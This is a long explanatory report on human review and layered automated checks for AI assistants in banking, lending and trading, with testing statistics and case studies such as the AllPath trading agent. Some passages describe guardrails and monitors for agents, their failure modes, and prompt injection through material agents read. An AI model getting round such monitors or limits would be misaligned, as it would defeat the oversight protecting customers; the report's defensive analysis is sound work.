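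In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that a larger group was also reluctant to follow AI. In 2023 they had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Yet participants picked the applicant it graded higher only about 55% of the time, even when the gap was two points. Those with AI advice earned no more than those without it.

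The system's bias also influenced the same professionals' decisions. One version of the AI used applicants' gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the other ignored both. Participants followed the two versions equally often, and the biased one shifted their choices against women and Italians. They rejected much of the useful advice but did not filter out the discriminatory part.

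Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment with loan officers. Lu says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the lending algorithm was already highly accurate and that officers improved on it by correcting a small number of mistakes. Decisions got worse when officers disagreed with it too often. Lu gives no error rates, so the article doesn't show how large the improvement was.

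### Do explanations, warnings and delays help?

Explanations have had mixed results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions shown with a language model's explanation. People followed the AI more often when they read an explanation, but much of the increase came on questions where the prediction was wrong. Their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

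In Lu's experiment, some loan officers could see the main factors behind each recommendation. They did not disagree with the system much more often than the other officers did, but they were better at choosing when to disagree, particularly when the factors seemed to contradict one another. They therefore wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals. The two experiments may have had different results because an officer can check a list of factors against the application, while a persuasive paragraph mostly gives the reader reasons to agree.

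Reviewers may also avoid explanations that could cost them money. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants overrode its profit-maximising recommendation more often. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment looked at the predictions and avoided the explanations. Reviewers paid by the number of cases they close would probably behave similarly.

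The limited evidence available suggests that warnings are weak. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants using a biased AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but those participants still followed it as often as others followed the fair version. The experiment can't show whether the warning had some effect, because no group used the biased version without one.

Human review may work better when it slows people down. In an Accenture study published by Fortune (2024), prompts nudged users to examine errors and possible errors in AI text. A medium amount of prompting seemed to balance accuracy and speed best.

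*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. None of the experiments above compared this with showing the system's output immediately, so the case for it in finance rests mainly on the reasoning that a reviewer can't anchor on a figure she hasn't seen. For the loan, she would read the agreement and record how the lender charges interest before seeing £193.33 or £216.67 on the screen.

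The same work recommends asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree. This would address the problem in Beck and colleagues' experiment, because approval would no longer be the easier choice. It would also make every correct answer more work to review, so it makes most sense for high-stakes cases.

### The Santander study of escalation notes

A person who receives an escalated case has to work from the note that comes with it. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), a paper from Santander's AI Lab, measured how often such notes were empty. In the study, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, decided invented banking cases, including credit applications, fraud alerts and sanctions checks. It could approve a case, approve it with conditions, decline it, escalate it or defer it until more information arrived.

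One system gave the model only a written policy. The other added fixed gates, which are code checks that decide clear cases without the model. One gate deferred any case with a completeness score below 0.15, and another escalated any case over $1 million with a risk score above 0.7. The gates decided 32.7% of cases under normal conditions. The second system also sent back very short or repetitive reasons and generated three candidate decisions before choosing one.

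Each system handled 300 cases in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,400 decisions. Software scored every deferral note from 0 to 1 on whether it named details of the case and whether it explained why those details prevented a decision. A note that scored below 0.3 on either measure counted as empty.

| Measure | Written policy only | With fixed gates |
|---|---|---|
| Empty deferral notes, normal cases | 27.3% | 7.4% |
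| Empty deferral notes, information removed | 45.3% | 8.8% |
| Correct decisions, normal cases | 42.2% | 90.9% |
| Correct decisions, information removed | 33.1% | 38.8% |

In the system with gates, about 41% of the notes the model wrote itself were still empty, so the fall from 27.3% to 7.4% does not mean that the model learned to write better notes. An overall rate of 7.4% implies that the model wrote only about 18% of the deferral notes and the gates produced the rest. The researchers gave the gates' notes full marks without applying the checklist.

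The comparison on normal cases is also uncertain, because the model deferred few cases under the written policy and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The difference was significant when the researchers removed information from the files, which is when a reviewer most needs a good note.

The large gain in correct decisions needs similar caution. The correct answers came from fixed rules based on risk scores, warning flags and completeness, the same kinds of data that the gates use. This gives a system with gates an advantage over a model that has to interpret a written policy. The researchers also set the answers before they removed any information from the files, so a system could lose marks for sensibly deferring an incomplete file.

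A note could get a perfect score without being useful. One example from a gate includes a completeness score of 0.112, below the minimum of 0.15, and a request for further documentation, but doesn't specify which document is missing. The checklist scores notes on features such as numbers, length and phrases like "due to", and a note can have all of them without making clear what the reviewer should do.

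The study still supports using a template when a fixed rule stops a case. The software already has the facts that triggered the rule, so it can state them reliably without a model's explanation. For less clear cases, a firm has to check the model's notes directly. It should also check whether wording affects which cases the system escalates. When the researchers reordered the facts and softened the language without changing any numbers, the decision changed in 33.3% of cases under the written policy and in 26.0% with the gates.

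### What a good escalation contains

The reviewer needs to know what to decide, which facts are missing or in conflict, why they matter, and what would settle the question. She also needs the deadline, links to the evidence, and a record of what the assistant has done and what it has told the customer.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant to set up a standing order for her loan payments. She calls it "a 6% loan" and says the lender quoted £216.67. "Customer disputes payment, please review" would be a poor escalation. A better one would read:

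> We need you to decide by 5 pm on Thursday how this loan charges interest and what monthly payment the agreement requires. The customer wants a standing order for a £10,000 loan over 60 months, with the first payment due on Friday. She describes the loan as "6%" but has not supplied the agreement. If the lender charges 0.5% a month on the remaining balance, the payment is £193.33. If it charges 6% a year on the original £10,000, the payment is £216.67. The customer says the lender quoted £216.67, but a rate of about 10.8% a year on the remaining balance would give the same payment. Software calculated all these figures. If £216.67 is due and we pay £193.33, she will fall £23.34 further behind each month. The assistant has asked her for a copy of the agreement because we need to see the interest clause and payment schedule. If it has not arrived by noon on Thursday, could you please call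 her? No standing order exists, and she knows that a member of staff is checking the amount. You can approve a payment, change it or refuse the request.

This note puts the question before the figures and recommends neither figure, so the reviewer should be less likely to favour the assistant's first answer. A stricter design would hide both figures until the reviewer has read the agreement.

If the reviewer sends a draft back for correction, she has to check the new version too. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that a chatbot acknowledged an error in a company's return on equity and then kept using the wrong figure.

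### Keeping reviewers attentive

A good note helps only if someone reads it carefully. As volume grows, reviewers have less time for each case. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found people anchor more on an AI's suggestion when time is short. Participants in their own study spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. At that pace, checking a suitability report with 40 claims would take 32 minutes, and many of the claims would be harder to check than a single figure in a table.

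Reviewers who take longer are not necessarily more careful. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones, and before any adjustment, time had almost no correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, slower participants missed fewer errors but also objected to more correct figures.

Errors can also be harder to catch when they are rare. If one draft in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99% of the time. She may go for days without seeing a mistake and reasonably conclude that close reading is wasted effort. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to meaningfully help people judge an AI when they know it is usually right. Improving the assistant can therefore make its remaining errors harder for people to catch.

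A firm can measure how attentive its reviewers are by planting known errors among the real drafts and recording how many they stop. Software blocks any planted errors the reviewers approve before they reach customers. If reviewers stop 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a statistical range of about 67% to 89%. If they also found 12 real errors over the same period, there were probably about 15 in total, of which about three got through.

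This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the estimate could be misleading. Based on the results from Beck and colleagues, a firm that planted only confused digits might measure a catch rate of 82% while its reviewers caught 31% of definition errors. As in tests of a second model, the planted errors should copy the assistant's past mistakes, including omissions and wrong assumptions about the client. The firm should also count how often reviewers reject sound drafts.

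Planting errors would at least make mistakes less rare, but evidence that it keeps financial reviewers attentive is lacking. Reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully, or they may learn to recognise the artificial cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the system, to check for rubber-stamping. Because this audit uses real cases, it can reveal rubber-stamped approvals that planted errors miss.

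### Safeguard or formality?

The strongest reason to keep people involved is that they may know something the system does not. An adviser may remember that a client plans to leave her job next year, even though her file doesn't mention it. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argues that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit decisions. In an older experiment, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave half of a large group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. The results were consistent with human discretion improving loan decisions.

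People can also apply values that a system leaves out. Some of Chan's participants overrode a profitable recommendation when they saw that the AI penalised borrowers for their race or gender. And a person can explain a decision to the customer, reverse it and take responsibility for it.

Expert supervision may improve chatbots' stock scores too, but the evidence is weak. When Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk reviewed and corrected the scores, average returns rose from 2.24 to 3.04 percentage points a month above the Spanish market, but the share of correct predictions fell from 57.9% to 57.1%. Ten months of returns from a few stocks are too little data to conclude that the supervision caused the improvement.

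*Crediting Humans* (2025), a study of consumer lending, notes that organisations use people in automated processes to assign accountability and liability, as well as to correct recommendations. Dreyfuss and Hoong likewise explain that legal risk gives US lenders a strong incentive to keep people in loan approval. A reviewer with 30 seconds and no access to the file may then take the blame for an error she had little chance of finding.

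Having a person involved can also reassure customers without improving the answer. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank that was considering a new investment in personal loans. Bankers saw the AI's advice and had the final say on what the bank recommended. The bankers changed the type of advice but not its average quality. The researchers then gave customers either the AI's advice or the bankers' final version.

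Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew that a banker had been involved, especially for riskier investments. A further online experiment found that the banker's involvement mostly increased their emotional trust. It found no sign that they followed the advice more closely because they expected it to be better. The added trust left customers better off because the advice was worth following, but it would have increased their losses if the advice had been bad.

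Reviewers may also be unwilling to challenge their employer. In follow-up interviews, participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they would put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

A firm can check its own records for signs that human review has become a formality. If reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds, miss planted errors or never open the client's file, their approval is poor evidence that an answer is right. The firm should then give them fewer cases or better evidence, and make sure that nobody is penalized for stopping a profitable transaction.

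## How should the checks be combined?

Reviewers and automatic checks all miss some errors, so a firm usually needs more than one check. A second check is worth having only if it stops errors the first misses, which is more likely when the two work differently. Fixed limits should come first, then inexpensive screening, and then costly review only when the stakes are high or the answer is in doubt. Some failures can still pass every check, as the operator of a trading agent found in 2026.

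### Checks that fail for different reasons

Different errors call for different checks. Code catches wrong arithmetic, comparison with records exposes an outdated rate, and someone who knows the client may notice an unsuitable portfolio. A limit on the assistant's permissions stops a payment the customer never asked for, however good the assistant's reasoning. A second model could review all of these, but it may share the first model's misunderstandings. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that adding layers would give no extra protection if they all had the same weaknesses.

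*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much the choice of second check matters. Software rules and several language models judged 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. A good check would have blocked 560 of them. The rules missed 13.4% of the 560, and one of the models missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Yang then paired the same model with another that also missed 10.5%. This time 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The second model missed fewer harmful actions than the rules did, but replacing the rules with it let four times as many through the combined checks.

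A check's score on its own was also a poor predictor of how much it added to other checks. An extra set of rules cut the share of harmful actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that a panel of three models had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of the harmful actions, yet caught two or three that each panel had missed. A firm should test a new check on the errors that its existing checks miss.

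Combining checks that work differently is not enough by itself. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a subject they were not written for. On another team's collection, where every check missed most cases, the rules' errors overlapped much more with the models' errors. *MAS-Guard* (2026) reports that fixed checks on routing, format and permissions reduced the success rate of attacks on groups of agents only from 27.1% to 26.4%. Neither study used financial cases as a bank would meet them, and nobody in Yang's experiment adapted their attacks to get past the checks.

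### Cheap limits first, people last

The first layer should check the limits that don't depend on judgement, such as what the assistant may do, how much money it may move and which facts it needs before it calculates. Software can test these almost instantly. Filters, comparisons with records and inexpensive confidence scores come next. A second model that reads all the documents costs more, and a person costs the most, so they should mainly handle cases the earlier layers could not settle.

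If an answer has to pass every check, the order of the checks affects cost and delay but not which answers reach customers. A system that asks an adviser to approve a £25,000 ISA payment before applying the £20,000 limit wastes the adviser's time. The system should also check fixed limits again at the end if a later step rewrites the draft, or if approval takes long enough for prices or balances to change.

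*Agent-Sentry* (2026) follows this order to protect agents from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Fixed checks on where each instruction came from settle most cases, and a model judges the few unclear ones. The model did well on its own in a setting tuned for it, but attackers can manipulate model judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a fixed check's rejection always stands, even when a model approves.

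How much review an action needs depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades a draft email as fully reversible, a block on a card as partly reversible, and a wire transfer as irreversible. On this scale, an unsupervised assistant that only reads records is less risky than one that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval, though access to sensitive data can change that ranking.

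For routine payments, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the owner approve each one individually, while *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends automating small payments for pre-approved purposes and escalating new payees or unusual amounts. The second approach seems more practical for everyday banking, because people who get too many approval requests start to approve them mechanically, a problem the first paper acknowledges. But a cap on each payment should be combined with a daily cap, or a faulty assistant could make 40 payments just under the limit.

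High stakes should trigger a review even when the assistant seems certain, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every attempt. The same model can need very different checks in different jobs. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) gives the example of a credit assistant. If it only summarises an applicant's file, a person still makes the decision, but if it can refuse the loan, the lender needs a record good enough to explain and review the refusal.

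The table below combines the evidence on each check with these tiered schemes. It is not a published standard or a tested design. Each row includes the checks in the rows above it.

| Assistant | Fixed limits and code | Records | Filters | Second model or confidence score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | Code does the calculations and confirms that required facts are present | Compare rates, allowances and products with dated official sources | Screen questions and answers | Use a score to choose answers for review | Staff take escalated cases and review a random sample |
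| Drafts advice | Add the client's risk limits and the required contents of the report | Compare every client fact with the file | Screen the draft for prohibited or unbalanced claims | Use a second model that has caught this assistant's past mistakes | An adviser approves every draft, with the file open |
| Acts on accounts | Add permissions and caps that the account system enforces | Confirm the payee, balance and contract terms just before acting | Screen every proposed action | Review unusual or costly actions | The customer confirms what she wants, and staff approve large or irreversible actions outside her normal pattern |

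A firm can't make a risky assistant safe just by adding an approval button. Hsu and colleagues would classify a system by how its reviewers behave. If the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the system counts as more autonomous than its settings indicate and needs stronger limits.

### How much does a second check add?

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong, and two checks each catch 60% of the errors. The number of errors left is:

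errors left = wrong answers × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the share of errors the first check catches, and b is the share of the remaining errors the second check catches. If the checks fail independently, b is 60%. If they tend to miss the same errors, b might be only 20%.

Each check also flags 3% of the 9,500 correct answers. If those false alarms are independent, the two checks between them flag about 561 correct answers (9,500 × (1 − 0.97²)).

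| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the first check catches | 300 | 300 |
| Further errors the second check catches | 120 | 40 |
| Errors left | 80 | 160 |
| Correct answers flagged | 561 | 561 |
| Answers sent to review | 981 | 901 |
| Share of reviewed answers that are wrong | 43% | 38% |

The second check catches 300 of the 500 wrong answers in both columns, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a 60% catch rate in either case. With overlapping errors, though, the first check had already caught 260 of those 300.

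The first check alone would send 585 answers to review. If the two checks' errors are independent, adding the second sends another 396 and catches 120 more wrong answers. At £10 a review, each extra wrong answer caught costs about £33. If the checks' errors overlap, the second check adds 316 reviews and catches 40 more wrong answers, at about £79 each. A third check with the same rates, independent of the others, would leave 32 wrong answers uncaught, but it would send another 316 answers to review to catch 48. Each added check has fewer wrong answers left to find, but almost as many correct ones to flag by mistake.

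These sums count every error that reaches a reviewer as caught, which overstates how many are stopped. If reviewers stop 80% of the 420 wrong answers sent to them, they approve the other 84. That is more than the 80 that both checks missed, and it brings the total reaching customers to 164. If reviewers stop only 31%, the rate at which people in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught errors of definition, about 370 wrong answers reach customers.

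Buyers can be misled by a check's miss rate if they don't know whether it counts escalations to a person as caught. In Yang's results, one model often escalated harmful actions instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if those escalations counted as caught, and 9.8% if they did not. A firm comparing checks should score escalations according to how well its own reviewers handle them.

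If 981 reviews arrive in a day and each takes five minutes, they will take about 82 hours, which is a full day's work for 11 people. Six people would have less than three minutes for each review.

### A trading agent with and without approval

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a layered system in use. AllPath is a personal trading agent that began running in August 2026 on a paper-trading account, which uses live market prices but no real money. It also kept a separate ledger that mirrored the operator's real holdings but could not place orders.

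Each of its strategies is a file containing the reason for holding a share and the rules for buying and selling it. During market hours, ordinary software compares the rules with current prices. Each night a model, Claude Opus 5, reviews the day and can propose changes to the strategies.

The code layer caps the value of each order and the number of trades a day. It accepts an edit to a strategy only if the file hasn't changed since the agent proposed the edit, the version number goes up, and the edit affects only the reasons and rules. The agent therefore can't give itself more authority or switch off monitoring. The software runs these tests when the agent proposes an edit and again before applying it.

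The agent layer is the nightly self-review. By default it gets at most 12 rounds of lookups, and it has no tools for placing orders or approving its own proposals. In the human layer, the operator compares each proposed change with the current file. For an order, the screen also shows how far the price has moved since the rule triggered it.

For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve every change that the nightly review proposed, and approved four out of six. One of the approved changes fixed a serious fault in a strategy for Nvidia shares. The strategy was meant to limit the holding to 12%, but the limit was written as 12 and the system measured holdings as decimals, with 12% as 0.12, so the limit never took effect. The nightly review found this error after the code checks had missed it. A simple range check, like VerifiQuant's limit on interest rates, would have caught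 it earlier.

The operator vetoed the other two proposals, which had both passed every code check. Share prices had risen above the levels at which the strategies would buy, and the agent suggested buying near the current price instead. The operator believed semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. Both views were reasonable, and a test of file versions and permissions could not show which was better.

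For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect without approval once they passed the code checks, usually within two minutes. The system made 56 automatic revisions, 32 on the paper account and 24 on the ledger, and the code rejected none. Changes from the operator's chats with the agent still needed approval. If the account's value had fallen far enough, all changes would have needed approval again, but this never happened.

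The automatic revisions added 19 rules, and the operator removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. On 31 August, for example, the agent gave four strategies a rule for selling options, and the operator removed it from all four on 8 September. A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, because an operator may reorganise a strategy for other reasons. Zhang concludes that human oversight still took place, but at a later point.

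That delay would matter on a customer's account. Waiting for approval had held up decisions for a median of 8.8 hours. Without approval, the rules that the operator later removed were typically in force for about a week. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval only as an agent demonstrates its reliability. Six proposals, two of them vetoed, would give a firm very little evidence to act on.

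The most worrying failure was in monitoring, not in a proposal. All four live strategies sat in draft status for days, and the software monitored only active ones. Their stop-loss rules, which sell a share if its price falls too far, were therefore off, but every page displayed the strategies as normal. No gate caught the problem because none tested whether monitoring was on. The operator found it by hand and added a permanent "not monitored" label. A label works only if someone looks at it, so a firm should also have software raise an alarm whenever a live holding has no active stop-loss.

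In another case, the broker's system returned a success message for a request but no order number. AllPath logged the trades as submitted and used up five rules that could fire only once on trades that never existed. The operator again found the error, this time by reading the journal.

One operator's experience with no real money at risk can show that such failures happen and who found them, but not how often they would happen elsewhere. It also can't show whether approval made the agent safer, because the market changed between the two periods. The operator was also the paper's first author and explained the two vetoes from memory. Someone trading with real savings might watch more closely, or intervene too much.

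Zhang's claim that the layers caught different failures also has little support. Across 119 proposals, a person rejected three and the code rejected none, although it cancelled three drafts that newer ones had replaced. This trial barely tested the code checks, so they may still be very good at stopping bad revisions.

### A design in which arithmetic decides

*An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) divides the work differently. A customer describes a goal in plain language, such as steady growth with a sale next month to fund a house deposit. A trading model proposes what to buy, hold or sell. A language model then investigates, and can look up recent news, recent share prices and the dates of company results.

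The language model chooses what to look up, but fixed thresholds determine how the system responds. If a company will publish results within two trading days, or its share price has moved by at least 10% in ten days, the system changes the proposed trade to "hold". If the price has moved by between 6% and 10%, the system adds a warning. Software also recalculates the price category from the figure the search returned and corrects the model's choice if it was wrong. Before any order, other code applies limits, including a default maximum of $5,000 per order and a halt after large daily losses. The customer then sees the trade, the reason and the tax effect, and must confirm the trade before it goes ahead.

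This makes good use of the model, because it can search flexibly but can't misapply the thresholds. It also can't propose a new trade or loosen a limit. Pishehvar calls the reviewer fail-safe for this reason, but that overstates its safety. If the reviewer crashes, the trades go to the customer unreviewed. If only the search for results dates fails, a trade the day before an announcement can pass on its price history alone. AllPath is more cautious and sends a case to a person when the analysis is unreadable. Where the stakes are high, a firm should treat a check that didn't run as failed.

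Stopping a trade can also be the riskier choice. The 10% rule covers sales as well as purchases, so after a sharp fall the system would change a proposed sale to "hold", even for the customer who needs a house deposit next month. AllPath's value caps never block the closing of an options position, because closing one reduces risk. A firm should decide for each action whether the safest response to doubt is to stop it, allow it or ask a person.

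Customers can readily confirm their own goals, but they are much less able to notice a failed search or a wrong tax calculation. When Pishehvar described the application, it had passed its integration tests but no real customers had used it, so nobody can yet tell how often customers would confirm a bad trade.

### Failures that several layers share

Layers that work in different ways can still fail together if they use the same data. If the assistant, the record check and the human reviewer all take the capital gains tax rate from the same out-of-date page on the firm's website, all three will use the same wrong rate and neither check will catch the error. In the earlier example, two independent checks left 80 errors in 10,000 answers. If a shared source is wrong for 1% of those questions, 100 wrong answers could pass every layer.

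Hsu and colleagues describe a similar risk at banks where thousands of staff build agents on one internal platform. A template that grants too much access would affect every agent built from it, but assessing any single agent might not reveal the problem.

A firm can look for these weak points by listing the model, data source and supplier behind each check. A fault in anything listed for every check could disable or mislead them all. For the loan, the assistant might use the product record while the reviewer reads the customer's signed agreement. If the two disagree about how the lender charges interest, the firm has found an error that two readings of the product record would have missed.

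The list should include the software that connects the layers, since AllPath's unmonitored strategies were a failure of that kind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends breaking connections, delaying replies and corrupting results in a test system to see whether the other parts contain the fault or spread it.

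### Delay and cost

Extra checks take time, but a faster check can cost more overall if it leads to more failed tasks. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared a fast permission check with a separate review by a language model on 64 ordinary tasks in banking, travel and office work. The permission check took an average of 1.33 seconds per task and the model's review took 4.80 seconds. The agent completed 51 tasks with the permission check and 57 with the model's review. If each of the six extra failures needed a £10 review, they would cost £60, probably far more than the computing time saved. The experiment couldn't show which check was safer because the researchers found no violations with either.

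Human approval takes much longer, and the delay can cause new errors. According to AllPath's agent, approvals for volatile shares took roughly 20 minutes to two hours. In one case, the operator approved a sale under a rule to sell above $1,050, but the price had fallen by the time the order went through, and the shares sold at $1,038.

An approval should therefore apply to a particular price, balance or set of facts, and lapse if they change too much. AllPath's approval links work once and expire after 24 hours, which is too long for a trade in a volatile share but reasonable for a change to a standing order. The firm also needs to decide in advance what happens if a customer faces a payment deadline and nobody reviews the case in time.

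### When people rely on the other layers

People may check less carefully when they know something else has already checked the output. One reason is automation bias, and another is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. The robot's marks were correct for most of the experiment but left out five defects in the final part. Students working after the robot missed an average of 1.7 of those five, about twice the 0.8 missed by students working alone.

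This kind of inattention would be hard for a firm to detect. Both groups of students looked at almost all of each board, took their time and said they had made a great effort. A log of how long reviewers spend on a case, or whether they open the client's file, might therefore not reveal it.

A second person can still be worth having. Two people who each find 70% of errors should find 91% between them if they work independently, but fewer if one relies on the other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested pairs of people searching images for rare targets. When the second person could not see the first person's marks, there was no sign of reduced effort. When the marks were visible, the second person spent less time searching but found about as many targets as the first and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs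 found more targets than people working alone.

The students in these experiments were searching images, and financial reviewers have more at stake. Still, if a firm has reviewers record their own judgement before they see the assistant's, it seems sensible to hide the results of earlier checks until they have recorded it. An "all checks passed" label beside a draft would probably encourage them to approve it without looking for what those checks missed.

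## How can a firm show that its checks work?

An "all checks passed" label is useful only if the firm has evidence that the checks stop the errors that matter. Evidence that a system and its checks work well enough for a stated use is called assurance. Firms get it from tests before launch and from monitoring and logs afterwards. A few hundred clean test results are weaker evidence than they seem. UK regulators mostly let firms judge how much evidence is enough, and their rules largely don't cover general chatbots.

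### A claim that a test could disprove

"Our assistant is safe" is too vague to test. A lender could claim something narrower:

> The assistant answers existing customers' questions about our 12 personal loans. We are 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its answers give a wrong payment, fee or deadline. This estimate applies to the model, instructions and tariff in use on 1 December 2026. It does not cover debt advice or changes to an account.

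Evidence for this claim would not justify using the same assistant for mortgages or letting it set up standing orders. The lender also has to defend the 1% figure, which should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether anyone could undo it. It needs a second claim about how often the checks stop sound answers.

### Testing before launch

The firm has to test the whole system, including the software around the model. Respondents to the FCA's 2025 consultation on live testing said that many models are not ready to use "out of the box" and need adapting to fit a firm's software. A supplier's benchmark score can't measure how the adapted model performs in that software.

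The best test questions come from real customers, with names and account details removed. Questions written by the project team tend to be clear and complete, while customers misspell product names, leave out the loan term and ask two things at once. The firm should keep some questions away from the developers, who might otherwise tune the system to pass those particular questions. It should also test the system separately for different groups of customers. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes one firm that used AI to refine its replies to complaints, then tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Other firms had simply assumed their AI's output was clear.

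A firm can use real questions to measure the service, but measuring a check this way is slow because a good assistant makes few errors for it to catch. Planting errors is faster and works for every layer, as it does for reviewers. The firm might use flat interest to test the code check, last year's fee to test the record check and an unauthorised payment to test the permission limit. If a check stops all 60 planted errors of one type, the firm can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of errors like those.

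The firm can then remove one layer at a time to see what each contributes. It should use saved drafts, so that any change in the result comes from the checks and not from new answers by the model. Suppose it has 200 wrong drafts and 800 sound ones:

| System tested | Wrong drafts released | Sound drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 10 | 60 |
| Without the code check | 31 | 56 |
| Without the record check | 46 | 41 |
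| Without the second model | 12 | 28 |

In this invented example, the second model stops only two wrong drafts that nothing else catches, but it also stops 32 sound ones. The firm might keep it for large payments and drop it elsewhere. A check that adds little in this test may still be useful as a backup when another check fails. The firm should therefore also make each check crash or time out, and confirm that the system withholds the answer.

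Someone who did not build the system should repeat part of this work. In the best-known US guidance on model risk, issued in 2011, bank regulators call this "effective challenge" and expect the reviewers to have enough competence and influence to get a model changed. An independent validator should choose some of the test cases, mark answers without knowing the developers' marks, and be able to delay the launch. According to National Law Review, the FCA found that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI.

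### What a clean test can support

Suppose the validator draws 300 random questions and finds no wrong answers. The error rate could still be above zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is:

chance of a clean test = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 300 cases it is 0.99%, so the lender could barely support its claim of fewer than 1%. The bound is approximately 3 ÷ n, which gives 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000.

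Even one error changes the sum. These are the numbers of cases needed to support an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence:

| Errors found | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The firm has to choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

At 10,000 answers a month, a bound of 1% still allows for nearly 100 wrong ones. The bound also applies only to the average over all questions. If one question in 50 is about settling a loan early, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six answers are correct, the error rate on that subject could still be as high as 39%. The firm needs a separate sample for any subject where mistakes are especially costly.

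Rewording a question adds less evidence than asking a new one. If the 300 cases are 30 questions, each worded ten ways, the answers to the ten versions of a question will tend to be right or wrong together. With a correlation of 0.5 between those answers, the test provides about as much evidence as 55 independent cases, and finding no errors supports an upper bound of only about 5% on the error rate.

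Finally, the markers can miss errors. If they catch 80% of wrong answers, an upper limit of 1% on the error rate they find means a true limit of about 1.25%. If they catch only 31%, as people did with errors of definition in one experiment, the true limit is above 3%. Software can mark answers about loan payments, which avoids most of this problem.

### Monitoring the live service

Customers will ask questions that nobody tested, so the firm should keep marking a random sample of delivered answers. It will probably also want to mark a larger share of the risky ones, but it must keep the two samples separate. Suppose 500 of a month's 10,000 answers are high-risk. Staff mark 250 of those and find ten wrong (4%), then mark 250 of the other 9,500 and find one wrong (0.4%). Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 2.2%, whereas weighting each sample's rate by its group's share of all answers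 gives 0.58%.

Complaints reveal some errors that sampling misses, but not errors that customers don't notice. A customer who overpays by £23.34 a month will not complain if she believes the figure is right. Overrides, where staff reject or change the assistant's output, are harder to interpret. A sudden rise in overrides may mean that the assistant has got worse, and a fall to almost none may mean that reviewers have stopped reading the output.

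A near miss is a failure that could have harmed a customer but didn't, such as a duplicate payment that bounced only because the account was empty. It deserves the same investigation as a payment that went through, because the checks failed in both cases. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Firms will therefore need to record near misses consistently, including those that staff fixed without reporting.

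Any change to the model, its instructions, a data source or a check can invalidate the earlier tests. If a supplier replaces the model, the 300 clean answers from the old one no longer support the claim. The firm should run a fixed set of past failures and planted errors immediately, then draw a new random sample. When a tariff changes, the firm must also update the test set, because some of its expected answers will be wrong. Suppliers don't always announce changes, so the FCA recommends that firms consider negotiating a right to notice of model updates, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

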